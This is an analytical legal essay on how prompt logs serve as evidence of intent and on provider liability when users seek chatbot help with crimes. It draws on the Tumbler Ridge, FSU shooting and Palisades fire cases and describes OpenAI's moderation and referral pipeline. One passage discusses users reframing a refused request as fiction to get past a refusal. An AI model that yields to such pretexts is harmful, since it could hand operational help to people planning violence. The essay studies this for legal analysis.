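# Intent, foreseeability and liability when users deliberately prompt AI models toward crime

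## Background: prompts, logs and the mental states the law asks about

A person criminally misuses an AI chatbot when they ask a general-purpose language model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, for help planning, committing or hiding an offence. Criminal courts must then decide whether the user is guilty and whether the company behind the model shares that guilt. Civil courts decide whether victims can recover money from either of them. Older technologies raised similar questions, but chatbots leave an unusually full record. Typing a plan into a chatbot usually leaves a dated transcript of both sides of the conversation on a company's servers, while talking it over with a friend leaves only the friend's memory as evidence. Most of the law so far is American, although one of the two best-known cases began in Canada.

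A prompt is what a user types, and a prompt log is the stored record of prompts and answers, with the account and time data attached to them. The provider is the company that runs the model and offers it to users. An integrator is a business that builds another company's model into its own service, as a bank might do for its customer help desk.

### From prompt to deletion

A question typed into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI's servers, where the model answers or declines. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The models may discuss violence when the question is factual, historical or educational, but should leave out operational detail. OpenAI concedes that the boundary "can be subtle", and that a message that looks harmless alone can look worse as part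 of a pattern across a long conversation. Refusals are saved in the chat along with other answers. At this point OpenAI holds a copy of the exchange, but normally only the user has read it.

Software then examines the text. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that score a text for signs of a prohibited subject), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Outside complaints can also bring content to OpenAI's attention, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. When the software finds a possible breach of the provider's rules, it attaches an automated mark, called a flag, to the conversation or account. A flag is a guess based on the text, so a novelist or a frightened parent can trigger one.

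Trained reviewers then open the flagged conversation. Their access is limited, but they can read the surrounding messages and look at the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account. After a serious breach, OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

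OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria. If the conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it refers the case to the police. The law on when a provider must make such a referral is a separate matter. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, including bans for violence, so the police do not learn of them. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's cannot read the chats, though OpenAI may alert them in rare cases of acute distress. This is OpenAI's own description of its system, published in spring 2026, and it gives no figures for how often each step catches the cases it should.

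How long the provider stores the record before deleting it (the retention period) depends on the company and on whether anything was flagged. The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Your data* (for integrators), and from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumer accounts).

| Record | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
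| Temporary ChatGPT chat | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
| Monitoring log of an integrator's traffic to OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default |
| Claude chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude chat flagged as a breach of the rules | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for a flagged Claude chat | Up to 7 years |

Both companies make exceptions for legal obligations and for security or enforcement of their rules. A user who deletes a chat sees it disappear at once but can't easily tell whether a copy remains. Under Anthropic's retention periods, the score can outlast the text by five years, so the company may still have a score marking a conversation as dangerous after it has deleted the text needed to check it.

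When a user reaches a provider such as OpenAI through an integrator, the integrator usually has the user's login and perhaps a payment card, while OpenAI receives the text. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that integrators send a "safety identifier" with each request. This is a code made by scrambling the username or email address, and it lets OpenAI tie a run of abusive prompts to one person without learning who it is. The provider may therefore hold an alarming conversation without knowing the user's name, which only the integrator has, and the integrator may never have looked at the conversation.

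Some integrators get OpenAI's approval for "zero data retention", which keeps their customers' prompts and answers out of the monitoring logs. In exchange, OpenAI makes the integrators responsible for their users' conduct and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. OpenAI still keeps uploaded images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

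### Four states of mind

A crime generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, which lawyers call *actus reus* and *mens rea*. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability and generative AI, starts from these two elements. A prompt log can capture much of the act, but a court has to infer the mental state. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute issued in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, ranks four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

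A hypothetical case shows the differences. Dana asks a chatbot to write a notice in the style of a bank and gives it to Lee, an acquaintance who has cheated people before. Lee uses the notice to take a retired man's savings. Only Dana's mental state changes from one version of the case to the next.

If Dana gives Lee the notice because she wants the man to lose his money, she acts with purpose. If she has nothing against the man and would be content if the scheme failed, but is practically certain that Lee will carry it through, she acts with knowledge. If she sees a real chance that Lee is planning another fraud, has no good reason to run the risk, and gives him the notice anyway, she is reckless, because she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk. If the thought of fraud never occurs to her, but any reasonable person who knew Lee's past would have considered it, she is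 negligent. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, whether or not the person notices any danger.

Recklessness requires awareness of a risk and negligence does not, and earlier warnings are a common way to prove that awareness. Just Security's guide gives the example of *People v. Knoller*, a case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour. Marjorie Knoller had heard repeatedly that the dogs were dangerous, and there had been about thirty incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or ran out of control. The California Supreme Court held that the mental element of the murder charge required her to be aware that her conduct endangered another person's life, which made the warnings relevant evidence.

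All four Danas could have typed the same words and left identical prompt logs. A prosecutor would then need other evidence to tell them apart, such as Dana's other messages or her dealings with Lee.

The mental state a prosecutor must prove depends on the offence. According to Just Security, most ordinary criminal statutes require knowledge, meaning that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if they didn't know it was illegal. Some regulatory offences require willfulness, an intent to do what the law forbids. Negligence is seldom enough for a crime, and where it is, the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care. Ordinary carelessness can be enough in a civil claim.

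### Criminal guilt and civil liability

The same conduct can lead to both a prosecution and a civil suit. In a prosecution, the state must prove each element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt. A conviction carries public condemnation and can mean prison or a fine. In a civil suit, the injured person or their family must show only that the claim is more likely true than not. American courts call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and Canadian courts call it the balance of probabilities. The usual remedy is money, though a court may also order the defendant to change its conduct. Because the standards differ, victims can sue over the same events and win even after an acquittal.

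A company can be the defendant in either kind of case. A court can fine a corporation but not imprison it, and prosecutors can charge its officers separately. Criminal charges over a dangerous product are rare. Just Security's guide describes one famous attempt, in which Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted Ford. The guide concludes that such a prosecution is possible but must meet a high standard. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict is weak evidence of exactly how high that standard is.

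### Two cases: Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in northern British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot. OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that about a dozen employees then debated what to do. Some read the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to tell Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

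OpenAI has confirmed the main events. Its vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that the automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral. The reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". The company also told reporters that it had considered alerting the authorities. The Journal relies on unnamed sources for the size of the debate and the advice some employees gave.

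The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were injured. The Wall Street Journal reported that local police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had at one point temporarily removed guns from it. The motive was still unclear at the end of February, according to AP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

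OpenAI found that second account only after the police released her name. Its system meant to recognise banned users who sign up again had not detected her. The company then passed the account to law enforcement. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, confirmed that OpenAI had contacted it after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

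OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria to cover users who pose an imminent danger without specifying a target, a means and a time. O'Leary admitted in her letter that the company would have referred the June account under the new criteria. She wrote that OpenAI had worked on them with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which may have been before the shooting. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts OpenAI had already closed.

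A local newspaper published a letter dated 23 April in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, who called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient". Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI, alleging negligence. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that some of the suits allege that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies.

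For most of 2026, the public knew of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats only through leaks and press reports. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California ordered their release on 8 December. She withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties work out a narrower sealing request. Her ruling describes a user who identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

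The Florida case came earlier, and its chats have been public for longer. Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire near the student union of Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee, killing two people and wounding six. Officers shot and arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student. The handgun was the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, according to a bulletin from the Virginia Fusion Center, a state office that shares threat information. AP's *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (2025) reported that Ikner had pleaded not guilty to two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder. After several delays, the court set his trial for 19 October 2026.

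Investigators found that Ikner had used ChatGPT heavily. His log contains more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, according to a Florida Phoenix report that Orlando Weekly carried. ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, so a long record is to be expected. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) notes that, according to court filings, more than 200 AI messages are in evidence, so the trial material is a small part of the log.

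On the morning of the shooting, Ikner wrote about self-worth and expressed suicidal thoughts, then asked about firearms, what had happened to other mass shooters, and when the student union was busiest. According to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*, ChatGPT appears to have given factual answers. Ikner also asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU. OpenAI says that the information was widely available on the internet and that the chatbot did not encourage anything illegal or harmful.

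A year after the attack, the authorities were still examining whether Ikner had planned it and what part, if any, the chats had played, according to News4JAX's *1 year after FSU shooting, records reveal suspect's ChatGPT messages* (2026). Florida's attorney general has since opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting.

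The first question is what each user intended, and when. Van Rootselaar's posts came eight months before she killed anyone, while Ikner's most pointed questions came within hours of the attack. The second is what OpenAI knew. In the Tumbler Ridge case, its employees had argued over the messages, but the public accounts of the Florida case concern messages that investigators collected afterwards. The third is whether OpenAI should have foreseen a shooting from what it had, when some of its staff feared one and its leaders saw no imminent plan. The fourth is what it should have kept, since it also stores the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people who will never hurt anyone.

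## What a prompt log proves about the user's intent

A prompt log is good evidence of what someone asked a chatbot and when, but weaker evidence of why they asked. In criminal law, intent usually means purpose or knowledge. Motive is the reason a person wants a result, such as money or revenge, and a person can have a motive without ever acting on it. Prosecutors seldom have to prove a motive, though they usually try, because jurors find a crime without a reason hard to believe.

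People also type violent questions because they are curious, enjoy a fantasy or are writing a story. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, spent months in online chats about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. An FBI agent testified that Valle's chats with 21 people were fantasy and his chats with three others were real plans. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap in 2013. The trial judge overturned that verdict, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2015. The judges had both sets of chats to compare, and the supposedly real ones read much like the admitted fantasies. The dates that Valle and his correspondents had set for kidnappings also passed without anyone acting.

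Unlike Valle, a chatbot user normally has no correspondents who might join in the crime. Unless the prompting is itself an attempt or a solicitation, the log is therefore evidence of some other crime.

### Typed it, meant it, acted on it

A prosecutor who relies on a log asks the jury to accept that the defendant typed the words, meant them and acted on them.

Who typed the prompts is often the easiest part to prove, but families share tablets and logins, and a provider's record links the prompts to an account rather than a person. The conversation may identify the writer if it mentions a job or a quarrel that only the defendant would know about. Otherwise the prosecutor needs location data or a witness who saw the defendant with the device.

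It is harder to prove what the user meant. The same sentence can appear in role-play, in work on a story's plot or in a nurse's question about overdoses. Some users ask about something they fear, and others are venting. Malkin (2026), in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*, cites OpenAI's finding that more than a tenth of ChatGPT messages express personal reflections. Malkin adds that chatbots often encourage people to spell out their thoughts, and may affirm an obsession or build on it. A conversation can therefore reveal far more than a three-word web search, but unlike a search history, it may contain a dangerous idea that the chatbot raised first. A user's "yes, go on" in reply to such an idea is weaker evidence of intent than a plan the user brought to the conversation.

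Time stamps matter most for the last step, connecting the prompt to the crime. Only a question typed before the crime can be part of the planning, though one typed afterwards may suggest that the person knew or feared something. A long gap between the question and the crime also weakens the connection, since people lose interest or change their minds. Even if the question was sinister, somebody else may have committed the crime.

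### The Palisades fire trials

Two Los Angeles juries have considered the case of Jonathan Rinderknecht. Federal prosecutors accused him of lighting a brush fire, the Lachman Fire, just after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters thought they had put it out. Prosecutors say it smouldered in the roots until strong winds revived it six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,000 structures. The October 2025 indictment charged him with one count each of destruction of property by fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and setting timber afire, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jonathan Rinderknecht*.

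The first trial opened on 8 June 2026. *Mistrial declared after jury deadlocks in arson trial* (Ding and Weber, 2026) reports that investigators reviewed thousands of Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT, which he used as a diary several times a week. In one, he asked why he was so angry all the time. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that months before the fire he repeatedly asked for pictures of a city engulfed in flames and floods, and swore at the chatbot when it responded that the scene was too violent. While he was at the fire, he asked whether a person would be responsible for a fire started accidentally by a cigarette. MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) reports an agent's testimony that he asked how to delete all his video messages from iCloud shortly after investigators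 served a search warrant.

Prosecutors had a good deal of other evidence. Camera footage and phone data put Rinderknecht near the clearing where the fire began, and investigators found his DNA on a barbecue lighter in his car. His account to an agent conflicted with his phone's location data. Passengers from that evening described him as angry. According to a pretrial memo quoted by Weber (2026), in *Palisades Fire suspect ranted about Luigi Mangione*, he had ranted to them about capitalism and about Mangione, the man accused of shooting a health-insurance executive. The memo also attributed his mood to a failed relationship and thwarted New Year's Eve plans. His lawyer, Steve Haney, replied that the idea of a man starting a fire because he had no date "speaks for itself".

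The parties mainly disputed whether Rinderknecht had started the fire at all, and the defence blamed New Year's fireworks. Intent was a lesser issue, because anyone who takes a lighter to dry brush on a hillside means to start a fire. Hannah, Watt and Andone report in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial* that Haney told jurors their question was "much narrower" than whether Rinderknecht was likable. Most of the chats were therefore evidence of motive, which prosecutors used to help prove an act that nobody had seen. That inference is weak, because many people resent the rich and very few of them commit arson.

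The cigarette question is closer to the act, but it could mean several things. Rinderknecht recorded his phone's screen while he dialled 911 and asked ChatGPT the question. The criminal complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), said he "wanted to create evidence regarding a more innocent explanation". The defence described him as a concerned citizen who had called 911 more than a dozen times. He could also have feared that he had started the fire by accident, and so without intent, although investigators had ruled out a cigarette as the cause. The recording is the best support for the prosecution's reading, because someone who only wants an answer has no need to record himself asking. But he might also have made it because he expected strangers to blame him.

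The request about iCloud is even weaker evidence. A man who learns that the police are searching his accounts may want to destroy proof of arson or hide something embarrassing but unrelated. Haney also pointed out that investigators had found no searches about arson or how to start a fire, and no purchases of fire-starting materials.

On 26 June the judge declared a mistrial, with ten jurors for acquittal and two for conviction. One of the ten, who gave only her first name, Syrena, said there was not enough proof. She thought Rinderknecht was "just being human" in his chats, and said she often talks with ChatGPT herself. She objected to the prosecution's use of the chats, saying, "It made me angry that they were putting his character down."

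At the retrial, a new jury deliberated for about two and a half days and, on 20 November 2026, convicted Rinderknecht of destroying property by fire and of arson affecting property used in interstate commerce. Prosecutors had dropped the timber count and rewritten the first charge to cover only the Lachman Fire, according to *Uber Driver Convicted in Second Palisades Fire Arson Trial* (2026). The new jurors also had instructions not to consider whether the fire department had responded adequately, according to The Irish Times' *Man accused of sparking Los Angeles wildfire in 2025 found guilty* (2026). Both changes addressed an objection Syrena had raised in June, that even if Rinderknecht lit the first fire, the firefighters should have known it was still smouldering.

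Eastman (2026), in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, writes that jurors cited Rinderknecht's testimony as key evidence. Yee (2026), in *Palisades Fire Suspect Jonathan Rinderknecht Found Guilty of Starting Deadly Blaze*, highlights the surveillance footage and the DNA on the lighter. Because the trials differed in so many ways, the conviction doesn't show that the second jury read the chats more harshly than the first, nor does the first jury's deadlock show that the chats were worthless.

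### Seoul, Tampa and Virginia

In the Seoul poisoning case, two men died in early 2026 after a woman gave them drinks containing sedatives. She admitted giving them the drugs but denied knowing that the men might die, so the dispute was mainly over her mental state. Police first treated the deaths as injury resulting in death, a lesser offence than murder. In February they changed the accusation to murder because she had asked ChatGPT how dangerous the drugs were and whether they could kill.

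Here the chatbot's answer matters as much as the question. If the suspect read a clear warning before she served the drinks, the log is close to direct evidence that she knew of the danger. She might still say that she disbelieved the answer or thought the dose was small, but it would be hard for her to argue that she had no idea. A search history would seldom show this as clearly, because it usually records what a person searched for but not the text they then read.

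In the University of South Florida case, prosecutors charged a man with murdering two doctoral students, one of them his roommate, in Tampa in April 2026. They allege that a few days before the students disappeared, he asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. If the date is right, he can't claim that he asked in a panic after coming across a death. He could still say that he was curious or that someone else typed the question, and prosecutors would need physical evidence to rebut those explanations.

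Malkin describes a Virginia case in which an 18-year-old, Ja-Zion Robertson, was sentenced to 25 years for first-degree murder. He had asked My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, what would happen if he shot people who came onto his property with hostile intent. Taken literally, the question is about self-defence, but a prosecutor would argue that it shows he was thinking about a shooting in advance. That matters because first-degree murder in Virginia generally requires premeditation. Malkin's account doesn't include the rest of the evidence, so readers can't infer from the 25-year sentence how much the question counted.

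Her other example is a 19-year-old whom investigators linked to a spree of vandalism in October 2025. He had asked ChatGPT whether he would go to jail, and wrote that he had been smashing car windscreens and had got away with it the year before. Although he typed this after the damage, it is far stronger evidence than anything in Rinderknecht's diary, because he admits the act and the police can check his account against the broken windscreens.

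### Getting a log before the jury

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in US federal courts and which most states follow closely, already cover what a person typed. Malkin writes that no established rules standardise the admissibility of AI records, which is fair if she means rules written for chatbots. Much of the scholarship she cites is about opaque or biased software, and those worries apply more to a program's output than to a user's own words.

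The party offering a log must first authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The standard is low. A provider employee can certify that the company's system made the record in the ordinary way, and investigators can compare it with the copy on the user's phone. In Rinderknecht's case, investigators had data from both the phone and OpenAI. A screenshot from a hostile ex-partner is less reliable because it may omit earlier messages.

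Prosecutors must still connect a genuine prompt log to the defendant. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had relied on a social-media page with the defendant's name and photograph without adequate evidence that he had created it. Similarly, an AI account in the defendant's name doesn't by itself show that the defendant wrote the prompts.

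The rule against hearsay restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that what they assert is true. It rarely stops prosecutors from introducing a defendant's prompts, because a party's own words are outside the rule when the other side offers them. The defendant has a harder time introducing his own messages that suggest an innocent purpose. An exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time may let in "I'm working on a novel", and the rule of completeness lets him add the surrounding messages when fairness requires it.

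The relevance test is easy to meet, because evidence need only make a fact that matters slightly more or less probable. But a judge may exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by the danger of unfair prejudice, meaning that it could push jurors to convict on an improper basis, such as disgust. Rinderknecht's images of burning cities had some value because they linked fire to his anger about inequality. But they were months old, showed no particular hillside, and were likely to stick in jurors' memories. A judge could reasonably have admitted or excluded them. Canadian judges have somewhat more room to exclude prosecution evidence, because its prejudicial effect only has to outweigh its value. In South Korea, judges decide guilt and juries only advise, so keeping a disturbing log from lay people matters less.

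A separate rule bars character evidence. Prosecutors may not argue that a defendant is an angry or violent person and so probably acted that way during the alleged crime. They may use his other acts for a different purpose, such as proving motive, intent, preparation or knowledge. These uses are hard to separate when someone has used a chatbot as a diary. Prosecutors could cite entries blaming the rich as evidence of a motive to start a fire where rich people live, but using the same log to show that he was always furious would be an argument about character. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes a witness who said Rinderknecht had "incel" energy, a reference to an online subculture of men embittered by sexual rejection. That remark is hard to present as evidence of a motive for burning a hillside.

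Judges can consider more evidence when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial than is allowed at trial, because they are assessing whether he is dangerous. Three judges kept Rinderknecht in custody, partly on evidence that he had threatened to burn down his sister's house. At trial, the character rule would bar prosecutors from arguing that he probably set another fire because he had made that threat.

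Prosecutors in *State v. Skinner* (2014), an attempted-murder case, read the jury pages of violent rap lyrics that the defendant had written, many of them long before the shooting. New Jersey's highest court ruled that such lyrics are inadmissible unless they have a strong connection to the details of the crime. That test is also sensible for a story written with a chatbot, because a story about a poisoning proves little unless it shares an unusual detail with the real poisoning.

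Experimental evidence supports the court's caution. In *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music* (2016), Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich gave people the same violent lyrics and told some that they came from a rap song and others that they came from a country song. Those told it was rap took the words more literally and found them more offensive. The participants were reading songs and had no verdict to reach, so the result applies to chat logs only by analogy. It does suggest that a label can change how people read the same text, so jurors may read a prompt log differently when it is presented as "messages recovered from the defendant's account".

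### The novelist, the spouse and the second try

If a novelist asks an AI model how a poisoner might avoid suspicion and a relative of hers later dies of poisoning, the prompt will look very incriminating in court. Her best evidence would come from outside the log, such as a dated draft with a poisoner in it or emails to an editor. A jury could also check whether the log includes questions about dialogue and chapter order. This evidence would not clear her completely, but it would supply an ordinary reason for the question, and the prosecution would then need evidence that fits the real death better than the book.

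A woman who thinks her husband is poisoning her food might ask an AI model which poisons a routine blood test would miss. If he then dies, her question looks the same as a killer's, and she has no manuscript to explain it, as a novelist might. Her other messages may help her, because someone who fears being poisoned is likely to describe symptoms and ask about doctors or shelters, while someone planning a poisoning has less use for that advice. But those messages also show her fear, which can be a motive for killing him, so a fair reader might find that the full log neither helps nor hurts her much.

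If a user is refused and asks again, saying this time that the request is for a story, that single retry proves that he wants the answer and not much more. Whether he is guilty of anything depends on why he wants it. A dishonest user invents the story to get past the refusal, but an honest novelist who forgot to mention her novel the first time would send the same second message, because the refusal prompted her to explain.

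The way a user retries can strengthen the evidence of intent. If he drops the plot as soon as the chatbot starts to answer and asks only about quantities or a real address, the story looks like a pretext. It looks even more like one if he tried several incompatible explanations, such as claiming to be a nurse in one message and a screenwriter in the next. Rinderknecht did neither. He complained when ChatGPT raised objections to his request for a picture of a burning city, which suggests that he had a short temper and badly wanted the picture.

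A refusal can also serve as a warning. If the chatbot explains that the requested act could kill someone, the user will find it harder to claim later that he was unaware of the danger, just as Marjorie Knoller could not easily claim this after the many complaints about her dogs. The warning helps to prove recklessness or knowledge even if he never rephrased his request. A refusal without a reason is a poor warning, because chatbots also refuse harmless requests.

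### How much one question is worth

A question's value as evidence depends on how much more often guilty people ask it than innocent people do. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of offenders who ask the question divided by the share of everyone else who asks it. To use invented numbers, if 30% of people who commit a certain kind of poisoning first ask a chatbot a particular question, and 0.1% of other people ask it, the ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.001, or 300.

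A ratio of 300 doesn't mean that the suspect is 300 times more likely to be guilty than innocent. It multiplies the odds that the other evidence has already established:

odds of guilt after the question = odds of guilt before it × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence puts a suspect's chance of guilt at one in ten, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 300 gives 300 to 9, or a chance of about 97%. If the other evidence puts the chance at one in a thousand, the odds are 1 to 999, and the same multiplication gives 300 to 999, or about 23%.

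| Chance of guilt on the other evidence | Guilty suspects who asked | Innocent suspects who asked | Chance of guilt for a suspect who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 300 of 1,000 | 9 of 9,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 of 10 | about 10 of 9,990 | 23% |

In the bottom row, the chance that the defendant is innocent is about 77%, even though only one innocent person in a thousand would ask such a question. A prosecutor who concluded from the second figure that the chance of innocence is only one in a thousand would be committing what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

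The starting chance has to come from something other than the question the suspect typed. It may well be one in ten or higher for a suspect who was in the house and had quarrelled with the victim. It is much lower if the police noticed him only because of what he typed, and lower still if he was found by screening a whole population for alarming prompts.

The same arithmetic applies when the question is missing from the log. If 30% of poisoners and almost no innocent people ask it, then 70% of poisoners and nearly all innocent people don't. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, which lowers a suspect's probability of guilt from 10% to roughly 7%. Haney's point about the absent arson searches was fair, but on numbers like these their absence would be only modest evidence of innocence. Starting a brush fire takes little research, so even fewer arsonists might ask, which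 would make the evidence weaker still.

Rephrasing a prompt after a refusal can be evidence of a criminal plan without proving one. Suppose 60% of users with a criminal plan rephrase a refused prompt as fiction, and 20% of innocent users do the same. Rephrasing is then three times as common among users with a criminal plan. If a suspect had a one in ten chance of having such a plan before this evidence was considered, the rephrasing raises it to one in four.

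It also shows a weakness in some of the expert testimony in the Palisades case. One prosecution witness said Rinderknecht's behaviour was consistent with that of a "revenge, or societal revenge motivated" arsonist, and an agent said research shows that arsonists do call 911. A defence expert said that calling repeatedly and staying at the scene is normal for an innocent person. The agent and the defence expert could both be right, and if guilty and innocent people call about equally often, the calls have a likelihood ratio near 1 and give the jury almost no evidence either way.

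Jurors in real trials almost never have figures like 30% and 0.1%. Providers could count how many accounts ask a given question, but they don't know which users go on to commit crimes. Jurors therefore have to estimate both shares from experience. Syrena, who often talks to ChatGPT, evidently thought that many innocent people confide in it as Rinderknecht did.

### Picking one line from thousands

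The ratio of 300 rests on the assumption that someone chose the question before opening the log. Investigators usually start from the crime instead, read everything the suspect typed, and pick out whatever looks incriminating. Rinderknecht had thousands of conversations with ChatGPT. In the Florida State case, the evidence is a small part of a log of over 13,000 messages.

Suppose that 500 different questions would each look equally damning after a poisoning, and that an innocent heavy user has a 0.1% chance of having asked any given one of them. The chance that he has asked none is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, so the chance that his log contains at least one is about 39%. Even if every guilty user's log contains one, the likelihood ratio for finding at least one is 1 divided by 0.39, or about 2.5. That raises the suspect's probability of guilt from one in ten to 22%, compared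 with 97% in the naive calculation.

The model is crude because it treats the 500 questions as independent, but a person who asks one dark question is likely to ask others. Fewer than 39% of innocent logs would then contain such a question, so finding one would be somewhat stronger evidence. A prosecutor who finds five dark questions from one bad week might wrongly multiply their ratios together as if they were separate pieces of evidence, even though a single low mood could explain them all.

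Very specific questions are much less likely to appear in a long log by chance. On the morning of the Florida State shooting, Phoenix Ikner asked when the student union was busiest. Few other things he might have typed would match the place and the day so closely, so even a long search through an innocent student's log would rarely turn up anything comparable. By contrast, many diaries kept for enough months will contain something like "Why am I so angry all the time?"

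Investigators could reduce the distortion by writing down what they are looking for before they open the log. They could also give reviewers who know nothing about the case several long logs, including the suspect's, and ask which one belongs to an arsonist. Nordskog, a defence expert in the Palisades trial, accused the investigators of confirmation bias, saying they were "choosing to look at information in a very sinister way". A blind review would have tested that accusation. It would also be a useful check on the defence, because anyone who has typed 13,000 messages has probably typed a few kind ones that a lawyer could quote selectively.

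## When the prompting is itself a crime

In the cases above, prosecutors used prompts as evidence of another crime, such as arson or murder. A user who only types a request has usually committed no offence. Whether the prompting is itself a crime depends mainly on what the user asked for. A user who asks for an illegal image, or tells a program to send out fraudulent emails, may not need to do anything more to commit the crime, whereas a plan still has to be carried out.

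Just Security says AI leaves the analysis of a user's liability "essentially unchanged", so prosecutors have to fit a prompt into an offence that predates chatbots. Attempt, solicitation and conspiracy are the most general options because they can apply to almost any serious crime. They are inchoate offences, meaning that a person can be guilty of them even if the intended crime never happens.

### Asking for a plan

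The Model Penal Code's rule on attempt, reprinted in Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires a "substantial step" toward the crime that is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The Code's examples include lying in wait for the victim, scouting the place, and possessing materials for which the person has no lawful use.

A request for a plan normally comes earlier than any of these. The user has not yet bought anything or gone anywhere, and can still easily drop the idea. A prompt that names the victim and the day may clearly show a criminal purpose, but so may a diary entry, which would not be attempted murder.

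American judges have considered whether typing can be a substantial step. In *United States v. Gladish* (2008), a man had sexually explicit online chats with an officer posing as a 14-year-old girl and talked vaguely about travelling to meet her. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction for attempted enticement, reasoning that if talk alone were enough, the requirement of a substantial step would disappear. Agreeing on a time and place, or buying a ticket, could have been enough. A user who asks a chatbot for a plan is not even contacting someone they believe to be a possible victim, as Gladish was.

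Some states require more for an attempt than the Code does. Saylor Academy's *End-of-Chapter Material*, from a criminal-law textbook, describes one test, which requires the defendant to come dangerously close to completing the crime. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man with no connection to a school entered its grounds, and his rucksack held a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached a pupil. By that reasoning, asking a chatbot for a plan is also only preparation.

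A prompt can still form part of an attempt. Asking when a building is busiest can be scouting, but a student looking for a quiet lunch might ask the same thing. If police stop the user on the way to the building and find a loaded gun, a prosecutor can rely on the question, the journey and the gun together.

### Asking a chatbot to join in

A person commits solicitation by asking someone else to commit a crime. The treatise chapter *§ 28.01 General Principles* explains that before the Model Penal Code, most American states had no general solicitation statute and banned only requests for particular crimes, such as murder. The Code's version also covers asking another person for help that would make that person an accomplice. Asking a friend to help plan a murder can therefore be solicitation even if the friend refuses, but typing the same request into a chatbot is not, because the Code requires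 a request to "another person" and software isn't a person.

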